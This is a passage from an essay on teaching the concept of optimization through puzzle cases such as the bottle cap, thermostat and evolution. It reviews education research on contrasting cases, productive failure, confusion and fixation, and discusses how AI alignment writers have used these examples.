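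Teachers can instead start with the case that most challenges the learner's own definition of optimization. The bottle cap is a problem for someone who judges by results, and the river is a problem for someone who judges by recovery from disturbance. For a learner who requires internal search, the teacher can compare a thermostat and a planner that produce identical temperatures. For one who requires adaptation, the teacher can use a highly competent AI system whose developers have stopped training it, since such a system generally doesn't meet that requirement.

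This second approach gets to the point sooner, but the teacher has to know the learner's definition in advance. In a group, a case that refutes one person's definition may not refute another's. The approach can also feel like a trick, especially if the first case is elaborate, such as a Go player with a champion standing behind him. A learner might reasonably reply that the example is too strange to matter.

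A sensible compromise is to ask learners for definitions first, challenge the most common one with a simple case, and then alternate between things that seem too simple to count and things that seem too capable to exclude. Evolution probably belongs late in the session because learners often have mistaken beliefs about it, such as that it works for the good of the species, and correcting these takes time. Nobody seems to have compared the orders with learners, so this advice rests only on which definitions each case challenges.

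### When to give the answer

Teachers should supply the facts about a case immediately. A learner who thinks that a thermostat calculates how long the room will take to warm up is judging a different device. Teachers should wait to say whether the case counts as optimization until the learner has given a verdict and explained it. Otherwise the learner can simply agree, and the teacher won't find out what they think "optimization" means.

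Another of Wentworth's exercises shows how teaching what optimization is differs from teaching physics. He placed a curved ramp on a table and asked groups to work out where to put a cup on the floor so that a metal ball would land in it, ideally on the first attempt. They could ask for measurements, and when they had a guess, he released the ball and they saw whether they were right. A definition of optimization can't be tested this way. The closest equivalent is a conflict between the learner's definition and a verdict they gave earlier, so learners should write down both.

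Some cases, such as the thermostat, have no agreed answer to withhold. A teacher who waits silently for the right verdict implies that one exists. It is more honest to say early on that researchers disagree, and to ask what else a learner would have to accept under each verdict. Existing courses already make a similar distinction. Ngo links to answers for the introductory exercises on neural networks but offers only prompts on whether a corporation has goals.

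Waiting too long to help is also a mistake. The participant in Wentworth's workshops could not think how to start any of the programs for the imaginary computer, and so never reached the obstacles the exercise was meant to reveal. Wentworth agreed that many of the exercises had needed more time. If a learner has no idea how to repair a definition, a hint or a second example will help more than further waiting.

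### How a session can fail

Because the list is so short, a learner may just memorize the verdicts: the cap isn't an optimizer, the thermostat is a controller, and evolution is a selection process. The teacher can check by asking about something new that works in a familiar way, such as the tank of a flush toilet. When the water drops, a float drops with it and opens a valve, and the rising water lifts the float until the valve closes. The tank controls its water level much as a thermostat controls temperature, but without electricity or a numbered dial. Someone who has understood the thermostat will notice that the tank refills after any flush, and that if the float's arm were fitted backwards, the valve would stay open as the water rose.

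After seeing four definitions fail in an hour, a learner may also expect a fifth to fail and conclude that the word "optimizer" means nothing. But all four definitions count the heating planner as an optimizer, at least if someone keeps its equation up to date, and none of them counts a brick lying in a field. Where the definitions disagree, each result still gives some information. Someone who knows that a thermostat passes the recovery test and fails the adaptation test can predict that it will cope with a cold night but will freeze a miswired house, which they couldn't have predicted from the word "optimizer" alone.

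In a workshop on conjectures, Wentworth noticed that many participants turned an intuitive idea into a precise definition and then stopped, without claiming that anything followed from it. He thought he should have emphasized that a conjecture usually needs some properties to assume and others to derive from them.

The thermostat can teach a learner something about adaptation without settling which devices count as optimizers. Suppose a device follows a fixed rule and gets identical readings in a normal house and a miswired one. It must then send the same signal in both. At 19 degrees, with a target of 20, the right signal is "on" in the normal house and "off" in the miswired one, so the device will be wrong in one of them. No such device can act correctly in both houses unless it is given information about the wiring or finds out by making a mistake. This is true whether or not the device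 searches.

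## What experiments say about learning a concept from puzzling examples

Teachers who use the bottle cap and the thermostat assume that people understand a concept better if they struggle with some cases before anyone explains it. Psychologists have tested this assumption, but on students learning about memory, mathematics, physics or scientific method. Applying their results to the optimization puzzles therefore means extrapolating from other subjects.

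Many of these studies report an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary). If scores follow a bell curve and the effect size is 0.5, the average student in the better group outscores 69 percent of the other group. With an effect size of 0.2, that student outscores 58 percent.

### Comparing cases before a lecture

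A clear lecture can fail because it explains differences that novices have never noticed. Schwartz and Bransford (1998), in *A Time for Telling*, illustrate this with scissors. Anyone can understand that a dressmaker cut some cloth with scissors, but someone who has compared several kinds knows that a dressmaker's shears have one large finger hole, which takes two or three fingers and steadies the hand, while a barber's have a hook for resting a finger. To help psychology students notice such differences in their subject, they used contrasting cases, examples set side by side because they differ in a feature that matters.

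In their first experiment, 21 undergraduates worked with simplified results from classic studies of memory, such as six people's lists of what happens on a visit to the doctor. For half of the material, each student looked for the important patterns and graphed them. For the other half, the student read a description of the patterns, with the totals already worked out. Everyone then heard the same lecture. A week later, the students were asked to predict the results of a new experiment, in which people would read an obscure passage about washing clothes with or without its title.

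The students' predictions drew mostly on the concepts whose cases they had analyzed. But on a true-or-false test of all the concepts, they got 93 percent right whether they had analyzed the cases or only read about them. A teacher who had given only that test would have concluded that the two methods worked equally well.

A later experiment, with 36 college sophomores in three groups, separated the effect of the cases from that of the lecture.

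| First 80 minutes | Next 30 minutes | Share of possible predictions made |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzing cases | Lecture | 43.8% |
| Analyzing cases | Analyzing the same cases again | 16.7% |
| Summarizing a textbook chapter | Lecture | 14.6% |

On average, the best group used 1.75 of the four relevant concepts, and the other groups used about 0.6. Students who analyzed the cases twice did badly even on patterns they had found themselves. They had noticed these patterns but apparently hadn't understood why they mattered.

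Analyzing cases also helped students learn concepts they had missed. In an experiment with 18 graduate students, those who overlooked a pattern in the cases and then read a chapter about it had a 44 percent chance of using the concept a week later. Students who had correctly summarized a concept from the chapter without analyzing its cases had a 26 percent chance.

These experiments were small, and all taught the same eight concepts about memory. Schwartz and Bransford also did not test whether students would do as well if they read the explanation first and analyzed the cases afterward. But the results give a teacher two reasons not to rely on puzzles alone. Learners who go from the bottle cap to the thermostat to evolution without then getting an explanation resemble the students who analyzed the cases twice. And a learner who can correctly say that "a thermostat is a control process" may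 have learned no more than the true-or-false test measured.

The three famous puzzles differ in several ways at once, so pairs that isolate one feature make better contrasting cases. A heater that is stuck on and a heater with a thermostat differ in whether the temperature affects the heating. A thermostat and a planner that produces the same temperatures differ in whether anything compares options. Two versions of the square-root program, only one of which calculates its score, differ in whether the objective appears in the program. Someone who compares these pairs will notice feedback, search and a written objective before hearing that researchers disagree about which matters.

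### What other comparison studies found

*Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) pooled 336 test results from 57 experiments. Students who compared cases did better than students who learned in other ways, with an average effect size of 0.50. The advantage over students who studied the same cases one after another was smaller, at 0.37. This supports showing learners the thermostat and the planner together, since people who study two examples in turn may not compare them unless asked to.

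Explaining the principle after the comparison seemed to work best. The average effect was 1.18 when students heard the principle afterward, 0.37 when they heard it beforehand and 0.47 when they never heard it. But all 29 results in which the explanation came afterward were from Schwartz and Bransford's three experiments, so the 1.18 average adds no evidence beyond those experiments and can't show whether the method works as well for other teachers and subjects.

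Another finding is that students gained more when asked to find similarities (0.68) than when asked to find both similarities and differences (0.28), which seems to count against using contrasting cases. But most of the experiments taught a single concept through two examples of it, and few of the tests required students to tell one concept from another. If both examples show the same principle, looking for differences can draw attention to irrelevant details. The optimization puzzles, by contrast, are meant to teach how a thermostat differs from a planner, not only what the two have in common.

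For lessons that have to distinguish between concepts, Alfieri and colleagues suggest a compromise in which students look for similarities before differences. A biology teacher who wants students to understand how plants differ from fungi could first ask what a cactus and yeast have in common. Similarly, learners could first explain how a thermostat and a planner both keep a room near 20 degrees, then look for the step that only the planner performs.

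Comparison also helped less when the test came on a later day (0.22) than when it was immediate (0.57). Learners who handle a new case well at the end of an hour may therefore not do so a week later.

### Problems before instruction

Before students hear an explanation, they can compare cases or try a problem that they don't yet know how to solve. In Manu Kapur's "productive failure" method, students try to produce several solutions to such a problem and usually fail to find the standard one. For example, they might invent ways to measure how spread out a set of numbers is. The teacher then uses their attempts to explain the standard measure.

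Sinha and Kapur (2021), in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, pooled 166 comparisons from 53 studies in which some students solved problems first and others received instruction first. Those who solved problems first did better on average on tests of conceptual understanding and transfer (applying what they had learned to a new kind of problem). The average effect size was 0.36, which puts the average student who started with problems ahead of 64 percent of those who started with instruction. The order made no clear difference on tests of carrying out a procedure.

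There are several reasons to be cautious about the figure of 0.36. Sinha and Kapur searched among articles that cited one of five papers on productive failure, so they may have missed relevant work outside that line of research. In about half of the comparisons, the groups differed in more than the order of teaching; some had different teachers, for example. Nearly three-quarters of the comparisons were in mathematics or physics. Sinha and Kapur's correction for unpublished results raised the estimate to 0.87, but it used only statistically significant results, so 0.36 is the safer figure.

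The case for instruction first comes from research on cognitive load, the demand that a task makes on limited working memory. A novice with no method has to search through many possible steps, which takes attention away from the principle, and may also practice mistakes. On this view, a teacher should explain the concept and show worked examples before setting problems. Sinha and Kapur's results partly support this view. Children in grades two to five and students learning general skills, such as how to design a fair experiment, did slightly better on average with instruction first. Sinha and Kapur also cite a 2020 study by Ashman and colleagues which suggests that the advantage of starting with problems may shrink as the material becomes more complex.

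The result on general skills may arise because students learning to design experiments sometimes try to produce an outcome they like instead of finding out what causes it, and nothing in the problem shows them that they have the wrong aim. A learner working alone on the bottle cap puzzle can make a similar mistake. If they decide that an optimizer must have a conscious mind, they may think they have solved the puzzle until someone mentions a chess program as a counterexample.

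In a physics experiment, Schwartz and colleagues (2011) taught 128 adolescents about concepts such as density. One group learned the formulas and then practiced them on contrasting cases. The other group had to invent formulas for the same cases before hearing the standard ones. Both groups became equally good at using the formulas, but the researchers concluded that telling students first can keep them from learning the underlying structure, which leaves them less able to apply it elsewhere.

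A definition that learners apply to new cases is the closest thing to a formula in the optimization puzzles. If these results carry over, learning Flint's definition before or after the puzzles should make little difference to how well someone can check whether a river meets it. The order would matter more for understanding why the definition includes a basin of attraction, or for noticing when another definition would work better.

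Sinha and Kapur also found that giving students problems before instruction had a larger advantage when the instruction built on the students' own solutions. For a teacher of the optimization puzzles, that means working from the definition the learner wrote down instead of giving a fixed lecture. The method's other features are harder to fit into an hour. Group work was associated with better results overall, but in studies that lasted only a few hours, students seemed to do better working alone. Sinha and Kapur warn against cramming too many of the features into a short lesson, though the statistical evidence for this was borderline.

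### Confusion that gets resolved

The bottle cap is a puzzle because it makes a learner's definition conflict with something they are sure of. Confusion from this conflict may help them learn, but only under certain conditions. *Confusion can be beneficial for learning* (D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments on scientific reasoning that tested this.

*Confusion* (D'Mello and Graesser, 2014) describes how these experiments and a related one worked. A student talked with two animated characters on a computer, a tutor and a fellow student, about whether a piece of research had any flaws. In some conversations, the characters contradicted each other, with one or both of them wrong, and the student had to decide whose opinion had more scientific merit. The program later corrected all the false information.

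Students who were not confused by a contradiction learned about as much as they did from conversations without one. Students who were confused learned substantially more and were also better at finding flaws in very different pieces of research. Many students were reluctant to admit confusion, so the researchers also inferred it from their answers to questions immediately after the contradiction.

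In another experiment, the program told some students that their correct answers were wrong. Those who said this confused them learned more than students who received accurate feedback. They also spent longer on a text that explained the topic, which suggests that confusion might help by leading students to spend more time on explanations. D'Mello and Graesser think the benefit comes from the thinking people do to resolve the confusion, not from the confusion itself.

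One weakness of this evidence is that the researchers chose which conversations contained a contradiction but could not choose which students became confused. Perhaps those who did were already paying closer attention and would have learned more from any difficult question. D'Mello and Graesser also acknowledge that these were laboratory studies and that the results might differ in a classroom.

Whether the confusion ends seems to matter too. D'Mello and Graesser asked people to work out why a device such as a doorbell had failed, and tracked each person's confusion second by second. Some people's confusion peaked and then declined, which the researchers took as a sign that they had partly resolved it. These people did significantly better on a later comprehension test than those whose confusion kept rising.

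This suggests that the same puzzle can help one learner and not another. Someone who accepts that a bottle cap is an optimizer feels no conflict, and would probably learn as much from a plain explanation. The teacher could try the liver and the bank balance instead, or ask whether the learner would also count a doorstop. Someone who is still lost after the Go player, the river and the sieve needs help more than they need another case. D'Mello and Graesser say they do not recommend confusing students who have little motivation or are at risk of dropping out.

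In her doctoral dissertation, *Interventions to Regulate Confusion during Learning* (2014), Lehman found that confused students wanted more information and feedback. Expert human tutors usually responded to confusion by explaining the material directly. But in two experiments with the animated characters, students learned when the help gave them a chance to stop and think about the concept. Lehman also describes a procedure that VanLehn and colleagues recommended after studying more than 100 hours of tutoring. The tutor first asks the student to reason toward an answer, then to explain it, and gives the solution only if the student can't reach one.

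A teacher could follow this procedure with the bottle cap by first asking what the learner's definition implies about the cap, and then which condition in the definition lets it count as an optimizer. If the learner can't fix the definition, the teacher can point out that nothing puts spilled water back in the bottle.

### Examples, non-examples and variety

A learner can misunderstand a concept by applying it too widely (overgeneralizing) or too narrowly (undergeneralizing). Counterexamples expose the same two errors in definitions. The cases a learner studies affect which error they are likely to make.

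It is fairly clear what counts as control by feedback. But if a teacher's only examples are a thermostat and a guided missile, a learner might conclude that feedback means having an electronic sensor. They would then include a smoke detector, which has a sensor but does nothing to the smoke, and exclude the tank of a flush toilet, which controls its water level with a float. More electronic examples would fit the mistaken idea equally well. The learner needs the smoke detector as a non-example to correct the first error, and the toilet tank as a more varied example to correct the second.

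Alfieri and colleagues describe an experiment in which varied examples helped in this way. Four-year-olds learned a made-up word, "blicket", from either one hat or two. Those who saw both a baseball cap and a fedora were more likely to apply the word to a sombrero than to an igloo, which had a similar shape and color. Children who had seen only one hat were less certain what the word meant. Those who saw the second hat could tell that a blicket did not have to look exactly like the first.

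The same review has less helpful evidence on non-examples. Comparing two examples of a principle worked much better than studying material that included an unrelated case, with an effect size of 0.82 across 24 results. In one such experiment, some people compared two stories, one about a general and one about a fire chief, in which several small forces converge on a target from different directions. Others compared one of these stories with a story about wine merchants that did not involve the principle and served only to keep them busy for the same length of time. The review gives little evidence about good non-examples, which resemble the real examples in every way except the one that matters, as the smoke detector does.

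The review also casts doubt on the idea that examples must be simple. Cases with extra, irrelevant details had a larger average effect (0.60) than cases with only the relevant ones (0.34), though this difference disappeared when the researchers looked at science lessons separately. Roelle and Berthold warn in *Effects of Comparing Contrasting Cases and Inventing on Learning* that students may need more guidance than an instruction to compare the cases if the cases are complex. This warning would apply to the Go player with a champion behind him, because a learner has to keep track of what the player intends, what he knows and what would happen without him.

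Using an idea in a new kind of problem is also harder than using it in a familiar one. Comparing cases had an average effect of 0.52 on tests where students could apply what they had learned unchanged, and 0.34 where they had to adapt it. The pattern was reversed in mathematics, so it isn't a general rule. Still, a learner who handles the toilet tank well after studying the thermostat has shown less understanding than one who can say whether anything similar happens inside a language model.

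The bottle cap is an inert object, the thermostat a machine and evolution a natural process, so a learner is unlikely to tie the concept to electronics or to living things. Closely matched pairs could first show which features exist, and these more varied cases could then show whether the learner recognizes those features elsewhere. But the experiments described here did not compare that order with the reverse.

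### When there is no right answer to teach

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the correct answer, and most eventually taught it. Psychologists agree about the memory effects in Schwartz and Bransford's lecture, and density has a standard formula. D'Mello and colleagues made sure that no student left with false information. But there is no accepted definition of an optimizer for a teacher to give students after discussing the bottle cap.

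This matters least for the findings about comparing cases. Researchers who disagree about whether a thermostat optimizes can still agree that it responds to temperature and does not compare options, that Hubinger and colleagues' definition excludes it, and that Flint's includes the heated room. A teacher can therefore still follow the puzzles with an explanation of what each definition requires, how it classifies the cases and what it is useful for. Learners can be right or wrong about all of this, so there is no obvious reason why preparation with contrasting cases should help less than it did in psychology.

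The findings about giving students problems before instruction are harder to apply to the optimization puzzles. In those studies, the teacher compared students' attempts with a standard solution, which showed them what their own solutions lacked. A teacher of the puzzles can compare a learner's definition with the published ones, but these have faults too. The learner may conclude that the last definition presented is the standard one. To reduce this risk, the teacher could show a case which that definition handles badly, such as the one-step equation solver if the definition is Flint's.

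Learners can fully resolve some of their confusion, for example when they realize that their definition counts every doorstop as an optimizer. But nobody can settle for them whether a thermostat *really* optimizes. They might instead discover that they were asking two questions, whether it recovers from disturbances and whether it searches, and that each has a clear answer. This may be enough, since people in the device study benefited even though they had only partly resolved their confusion. However, the devices in that study had a definite fault to find, and a learner who doesn't accept the split into two questions may just remain confused.

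Group discussion may be the method that suffers most. *Is confusion in the classroom really such a bad thing*, an article in the education newspaper Schools Week, describes research in which students discussed wrong answers to a question. When about half the class started with the right answer, many more had it afterward, and most of those who changed their minds went from a wrong answer to the right one. Suppose half of a group thinks a thermostat is an optimizer, and after a discussion 80 percent do. The teacher can't tell from the vote alone whether the group found a good argument or had one persuasive speaker.

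Because optimization has no agreed definition, teachers are limited in which cases they can use as non-examples. A bottle cap works as a non-example because hardly anyone thinks it is an optimizer, and a chess program works as an example, but a thermostat works as neither. If a teacher presents a thermostat as a non-example anyway, learners will pick up the teacher's preferred definition without seeing an argument for it.

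Researchers could test the puzzles directly without first agreeing on a definition. They could randomly assign learners to work through the cases either before or after hearing an explanation of the main definitions. A week later, both groups would predict what unfamiliar devices do when their wiring is reversed, say how each definition classifies each device, and choose a definition for a stated purpose. The first two tasks have correct answers, and graders who don't know which group a learner was in could judge the third.

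Such a study would need about 120 learners in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.36, Sinha and Kapur's average. A fellowship with four paid places is too small for this, but an online course could run the study by randomly varying the order in which people see its pages.

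## Whether a shared stock of puzzles trains judgment or narrows it

The experiments on comparing cases and on confusion measured what individual students learned. They don't show what happens to a field when most of its members start from the same few examples. Shared examples might give researchers a common sense of what matters, or lead them all to overlook the same things.

### Learning likeness without rules

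The best-known argument for shared examples comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. His *Second Thoughts on Paradigms* notes that physics students often understand a chapter perfectly but can't solve the problems at the end of it. Usually they don't know which equations fit the situation, and they make progress once they see that the new problem resembles one they have already solved. Kuhn called a community's shared solved problems "exemplars". Scientists use them too. Galileo learned to see a ball that rolls down one slope and up another as a kind of pendulum, because both return to the height they started from. Huygens treated a swinging solid object as many small pendulums joined together, and Daniel Bernoulli used Huygens's pendulum to work out how fast water leaves a hole in a tank.

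Kuhn's simplest example is a boy, Johnny, whose father teaches him to recognize swans, geese and ducks by correcting his guesses. Johnny becomes as good at it as his father, though he may be unable to define a swan. Kuhn argued that Johnny would gain nothing by replacing this skill with a rule. If the rule closely fit the swans he had seen, he would fail to recognize a slightly unusual one. With a looser rule, he would have names for birds halfway between swans and geese, and would lose the useful information that there are no such birds.

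Someone who has studied the thermostat may likewise see at once that a flush toilet resembles it, without having decided what an optimizer is. But Kuhn stressed that a learner must at first be told which examples belong together. Johnny's father can do this because he knows the right answers, whereas nobody can tell a student in the same way whether a thermostat is an optimizer. Teachers also chose the puzzle cases because they lie between groups, unlike Johnny's birds, which fall into separate ones.

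Comparing a plant with the thermostat, the bottle cap and evolution does little to settle whether it is an optimizer. Suppose we describe each case by whether it makes an outcome reliable, corrects deviations, tries alternatives and contains a written objective. If a plant does only the first two, it is equally close to all three puzzles, because it differs from each in one feature. The thermostat also has a written objective, evolution also tries alternatives, and the bottle cap does not correct deviations. The puzzles can teach a student which features to look for, but not which of them make something an optimizer.

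Kuhn also gave a reason to be wary of a definition that fits every known case. One could define electrical resistance as voltage divided by current, or as what a Wheatstone bridge, a measuring instrument, reads. Suppose the two have always agreed, until someone applies a much higher voltage and finds that the ratio changes. The second definition makes this an exception to Ohm's law, while the first doesn't allow exceptions, so the resistance must have changed. Similarly, definitions of optimization based on internal search and on recovery from disturbance agree about the bottle cap but disagree about the thermostat.

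### A common test

A shared case makes it harder for researchers to test a definition only on examples that suit it. After Filan published the bottle cap example in 2018, several writers had to address it. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues used it on their first page to explain why they looked at a system's internal structure. Demski, replying to them in *Selection vs Control*, accepted that nobody needs to worry about bottle caps but asked how their definition treated plants. Flint gave the cap and the liver a section each in *The ground of optimization* in 2020, and *Defining optimization* calls the capped bottle the "canonical example" of this kind of difficulty.

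Familiar cases also save time. One of Filan's readers proposed that an optimizer needs some awareness of a system's state, at least two possible behaviors that affect it, and a connection between the awareness and the behaviors that tends to increase some objective, then checked this against known cases in a few lines. The bottle cap fails because it has no senses and only one behavior. The liver senses the blood but not its owner's bank balance, so it isn't optimizing the balance. Bubbles rising through a liquid pass only if we say they could have moved another way, and the reader was happy to leave that case vague.

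Kuhn argued that people who have absorbed the same literature communicate easily with one another but often misunderstand outsiders. The thermostat is useful here because people in many fields know it. Adlam and colleagues, who write about quantum physics, call it a "standard example" before setting it aside. Ferreira classifies it as a "delegated system", not a "delegated agent", because it compares the temperature with a setting but never judges what matters. A reader can see from these judgments that both use "agent" more strictly than McCarthy would have needed to. The bottle cap seems much less well known outside AI alignment.

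### A one-sided diet

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein traced many philosophical confusions to a one-sided diet in which "one nourishes one's thinking with only one kind of example". A familiar word brings a typical case to mind, and people start to treat that case as the word's meaning.

The warning doesn't obviously apply to a bottle cap, a thermostat and evolution, which are very different from one another. Teachers also use them to challenge the typical idea of an optimizer, which for many people is probably a person or a program looking for the best option. But the three share features that a learner may not notice. Each is associated with one kind of result, whereas a language model may write a poem and then repair a program. None of the three can describe its own aims, truthfully or not.

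An inherited example can also affect a field's vocabulary. Alignment researchers once called unintended optimizers "optimization daemons". Hubinger and colleagues objected that this term came out of discussions of humans and evolution and made the systems sound too much like people. They proposed "mesa-optimizer" instead, by which they meant a network that runs a certain kind of algorithm, not a smaller agent emerging inside it. Yet they also used humans and evolution to illustrate the new term. *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a tutorial from November 2026, does the same, with contraception and the taste for sweet food as examples, so a physicist who learns about mesa-optimizers there may still picture something like a person.

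Some faults in definitions are hard to find with the inherited cases. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticizes definitions that compare a system with the version of it that would best achieve a goal. If a mouse wanders around a grid with no cheese, nothing it does changes its chance of getting any. All its possible behaviors are equally good, so wandering at random counts as pursuing cheese perfectly. Under such a definition, everything is goal-directed toward whatever it can't influence. The formula that Everitt and colleagues used for language models gives no answer here, because it divides by the difference between the mouse's score when it fully uses its abilities and its score when it acts at random, and that difference is zero. The three famous puzzles would probably not have suggested this problem, because each involves something that strongly affects the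 outcome.

### Experiments on fixation

Psychologists have measured how a familiar method can keep people from noticing a better one. In 1942 Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people measured out water with three jars. To get 100 units from jars that hold 21, 127 and 3, one can fill the largest, pour off 21, and then pour off 3 twice. After several such problems, people were asked to get 20 units from jars that hold 23, 49 and 3. The same method works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but 23 − 3 is simpler.

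Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report in *Inflexibility of Experts* that more than 80 percent of Luchins's participants missed the shorter method on problems like this. On a later problem that only the shorter method could solve, 64 percent failed, compared with 5 percent of people who had not practiced the longer method first.

Bilalić and colleagues then tested strong chess players on a position that could be won either by a famous checkmate in five moves, which begins with the usual setup for a queen sacrifice, or by a less familiar checkmate in three. Players had unlimited time and knew to look for the shortest win. The researchers also showed both solutions to 12 other experts and asked them to guess how many players would find the shorter one.

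| Players | Found the shorter win | Experts' average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 100% | Not reported |
| International masters | 50% | 86% |
| Masters | 18% | 74% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | 59% |

Every chess player who missed the shorter win found it after the researchers moved one piece so that the famous checkmate no longer worked. They had the skill to find it, but the familiar solution had reduced their performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker. All of them had looked for something better, typically for 7 to 10 seconds. *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) reports eye-movement evidence that a player's first idea keeps directing attention to information that fits it, even while the player believes they are looking for alternatives.

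Something similar could happen to a researcher who asks of every new system whether it contains a search. The question works well on bottle caps and chess programs, so the researcher may never look for a better one. But the comparison with chess is limited, because everyone agrees that mate in three is shorter than mate in five, while nobody has shown that one definition of optimization is best. A field also has many members, and some may question a definition that others accept, as Demski did with the internal-search definition the year it appeared.

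Fixation is also weaker when the familiar answer is clearly bad. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found that when the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it. A definition that counts a bottle cap as an optimizer is like such a blunder, because almost anyone can see that something is wrong with it. A definition that handles all the familiar cases acceptably is a greater danger.

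The grandmasters, who presumably knew the most chess patterns, were the least fixated. This suggests that researchers should learn more examples. Bilalić and colleagues also describe a less encouraging study, in which bridge experts played under altered rules. The experts still beat the novices, but changes to the deep structure of the game troubled them more than they troubled the novices. Bilalić and colleagues don't take this as evidence that experts are inflexible at what they know, since bridge with new rules is a new game. But researchers who learned about optimization from thermostats and now study language models may be in a similar position to those bridge experts.

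### The Gettier cases

Philosophers who study knowledge have relied on a shared stock of counterexamples for more than sixty years. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two cases against the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, which many philosophers had accepted. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief is true and justified, but hardly any philosopher would say he knows it.

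One possible repair is to require that the belief not depend on a false one. This deals with Smith, who wrongly believed that Jones would get the job. But in a later case, Henry drives through an area full of fake barns and happens to look at the only real one. He correctly believes it is a barn and hasn't inferred this from anything false, yet many philosophers deny that he knows it. They call both examples "Gettier cases", although Smith's evidence was about the wrong man and Henry really does see a barn. In surveys of ordinary people, most deny that someone like Smith has knowledge, but many say that Henry has it. The philosophers Peter Blouw, Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri argued for dropping the label because the cases are so varied.

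This lesson carries over well. People may call a bottle cap, a thermostat and a liver that keeps its owner earning "not really optimizers" for different reasons. The cap doesn't respond to the water, the thermostat doesn't compare options, and the liver regulates something other than money. A condition that excludes one of them may not exclude the others.

Philosophers also began to ask whose intuitions the Gettier cases reveal. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported giving one such case to American students. Of 66 students with a Western background, 26 percent said the person in the story really knew, compared with 57 percent of 23 students with an East Asian background. Later studies did not reproduce this difference, and a comparison of people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States found broadly similar judgments.

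Nobody seems to have run such a survey on bottle caps and thermostats. The published verdicts come largely from people who read the same forum, so they might agree because of what they have read. The later results on knowledge are mildly reassuring, but they concern a word everyone uses daily. People outside the field rarely need to decide whether something is an optimizer, and may not have stable intuitions about it.

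### What became of the bottle cap

Some researchers give Filan's example a lot of credit. One nominated his post for LessWrong's annual review, describing it as a clear reason to care about an optimizer's internals and saying it had helped motivate that approach in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Another reader wrote that it had helped them think more clearly about what is and isn't an optimizer.

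Filan was less positive when he reviewed his own post. He still endorsed it, and said it expressed a view that shaped his research, that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works. But he thought its main contribution was to ask for a definition that avoids its counterexamples and that someone could ideally check by examining a system's mechanism. As far as he knew, nobody had developed one. He concluded that the post had not started a fruitful public conversation, and that any value it had lay in how it had changed other people's thinking.

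Part of this verdict now looks too harsh. Filan probably wrote it before Flint's essay appeared, since LessWrong began its review of 2018's posts in late 2019. The essay discussed both of Filan's examples, and its readers, including Filan, argued about them in detail. But Flint's definition doesn't give programmers the test of source code that Filan had asked for. In a 2021 AXRP interview, Hubinger still called optimization "notoriously difficult to define", and *Defining optimization* reports that there is no accepted formal definition.

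Newcomers still start with the same posts. In *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, which was online by June 2026, a LessWrong reader asked whether there was a generally accepted threshold between the two, or whether the difference depended on the observer. Someone replied that defining the difference exactly was an open research question, but that roughly, a thing is more like an optimizer the more successfully it reaches a target from any starting point and despite any obstacle. They recommended Filan's 2018 post and Flint's 2020 post.

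It also gave a more recent example. A base language model is clearly intelligent, but it may do something radically different if the prompt changes, whereas AlphaGo always plays Go to win. The newcomer found this helpful and said the question now seemed to be one of degree. Flint had reached the same view in the essay the newcomer was about to read.

### Hard puzzles or stale ones?

This record may reflect how hard the puzzles are. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of knowledge either, and people want to define optimization for several purposes, which may require different definitions. The field has still made progress without settling the question. In 2018 Filan could say only that a better definition should refer to a system's internal workings. Researchers can now choose among definitions based on search, recovery and adaptation, and say where each one fails.

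The other explanation is that the examples have become less useful. Those three definitions all exclude the bottle cap, so it can't help anyone choose among them, though the thermostat and evolution still can.

Newer problems also come from outside the standard puzzles, and people would be unlikely to discover this one by asking whether a thermostat is an optimizer. Flint describes an optimizing system as physically closed and as moving from many states to few. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* points out that this can't be literally true of exact physical states, because the laws of physics are reversible. In a closed system, eight different arrangements of atoms must lead to eight different arrangements later. They can become alike only in some coarser respect, such as temperature. A heated room can settle near 20 degrees from many starting points because traces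 of its earlier state remain in the exact motion of the atoms in the room and its surroundings.

The newcomer's exchange is weak evidence that the examples are stale. It is a single conversation, the person who replied added a current example, and *The ground of optimization* works through nine cases, from a computer program to the whole universe. An example also doesn't become stale just by getting old. Physics students still begin with balls on slopes, but they go on to many other problems, and researchers have newer results to build on.

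A lack of testing may be a bigger problem than age. Altair once wrote that it was hard to see how experiments would be relevant to the mathematical study of agents. A reader objected that long chains of abstract reasoning go wrong without regular checks against reality, and that researchers could easily test their theories on AI models that already act somewhat like agents. Another reader replied that pure thought had produced many important concepts, including Galileo's instantaneous speed and Turing's computing machine. The first reader answered that such theories succeeded only because people later compared them with observations.

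The critic has the stronger argument where AI safety is concerned. People can invent a definition without an experiment, but they need experiments to learn whether it helps predict what a trained system will do. Progress has been slow mostly because the question is hard, and another discussion of the bottle cap is unlikely to make it easier.

### Remedies and their drawbacks

Learners could invent their own cases. Filan's method for the Go player is easy to copy because it only requires adding a backup that never has to act. Suppose a house has a second thermostat that takes over if the first one fails. The room would stay at 20 degrees even without the first thermostat, so under a definition that compares the world with and without it, the first thermostat does not count as optimizing, although it alone is controlling the temperature. A learner who constructs this example has understood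 what is wrong with the definition.

The objection to having learners invent their own cases is that nobody else knows a new case, so it can't serve as a common test. It may also depend on a mistake, like the one-way bottle cap that would violate the second law of thermodynamics. Other people would have to check each new case, and most would probably not be worth keeping.

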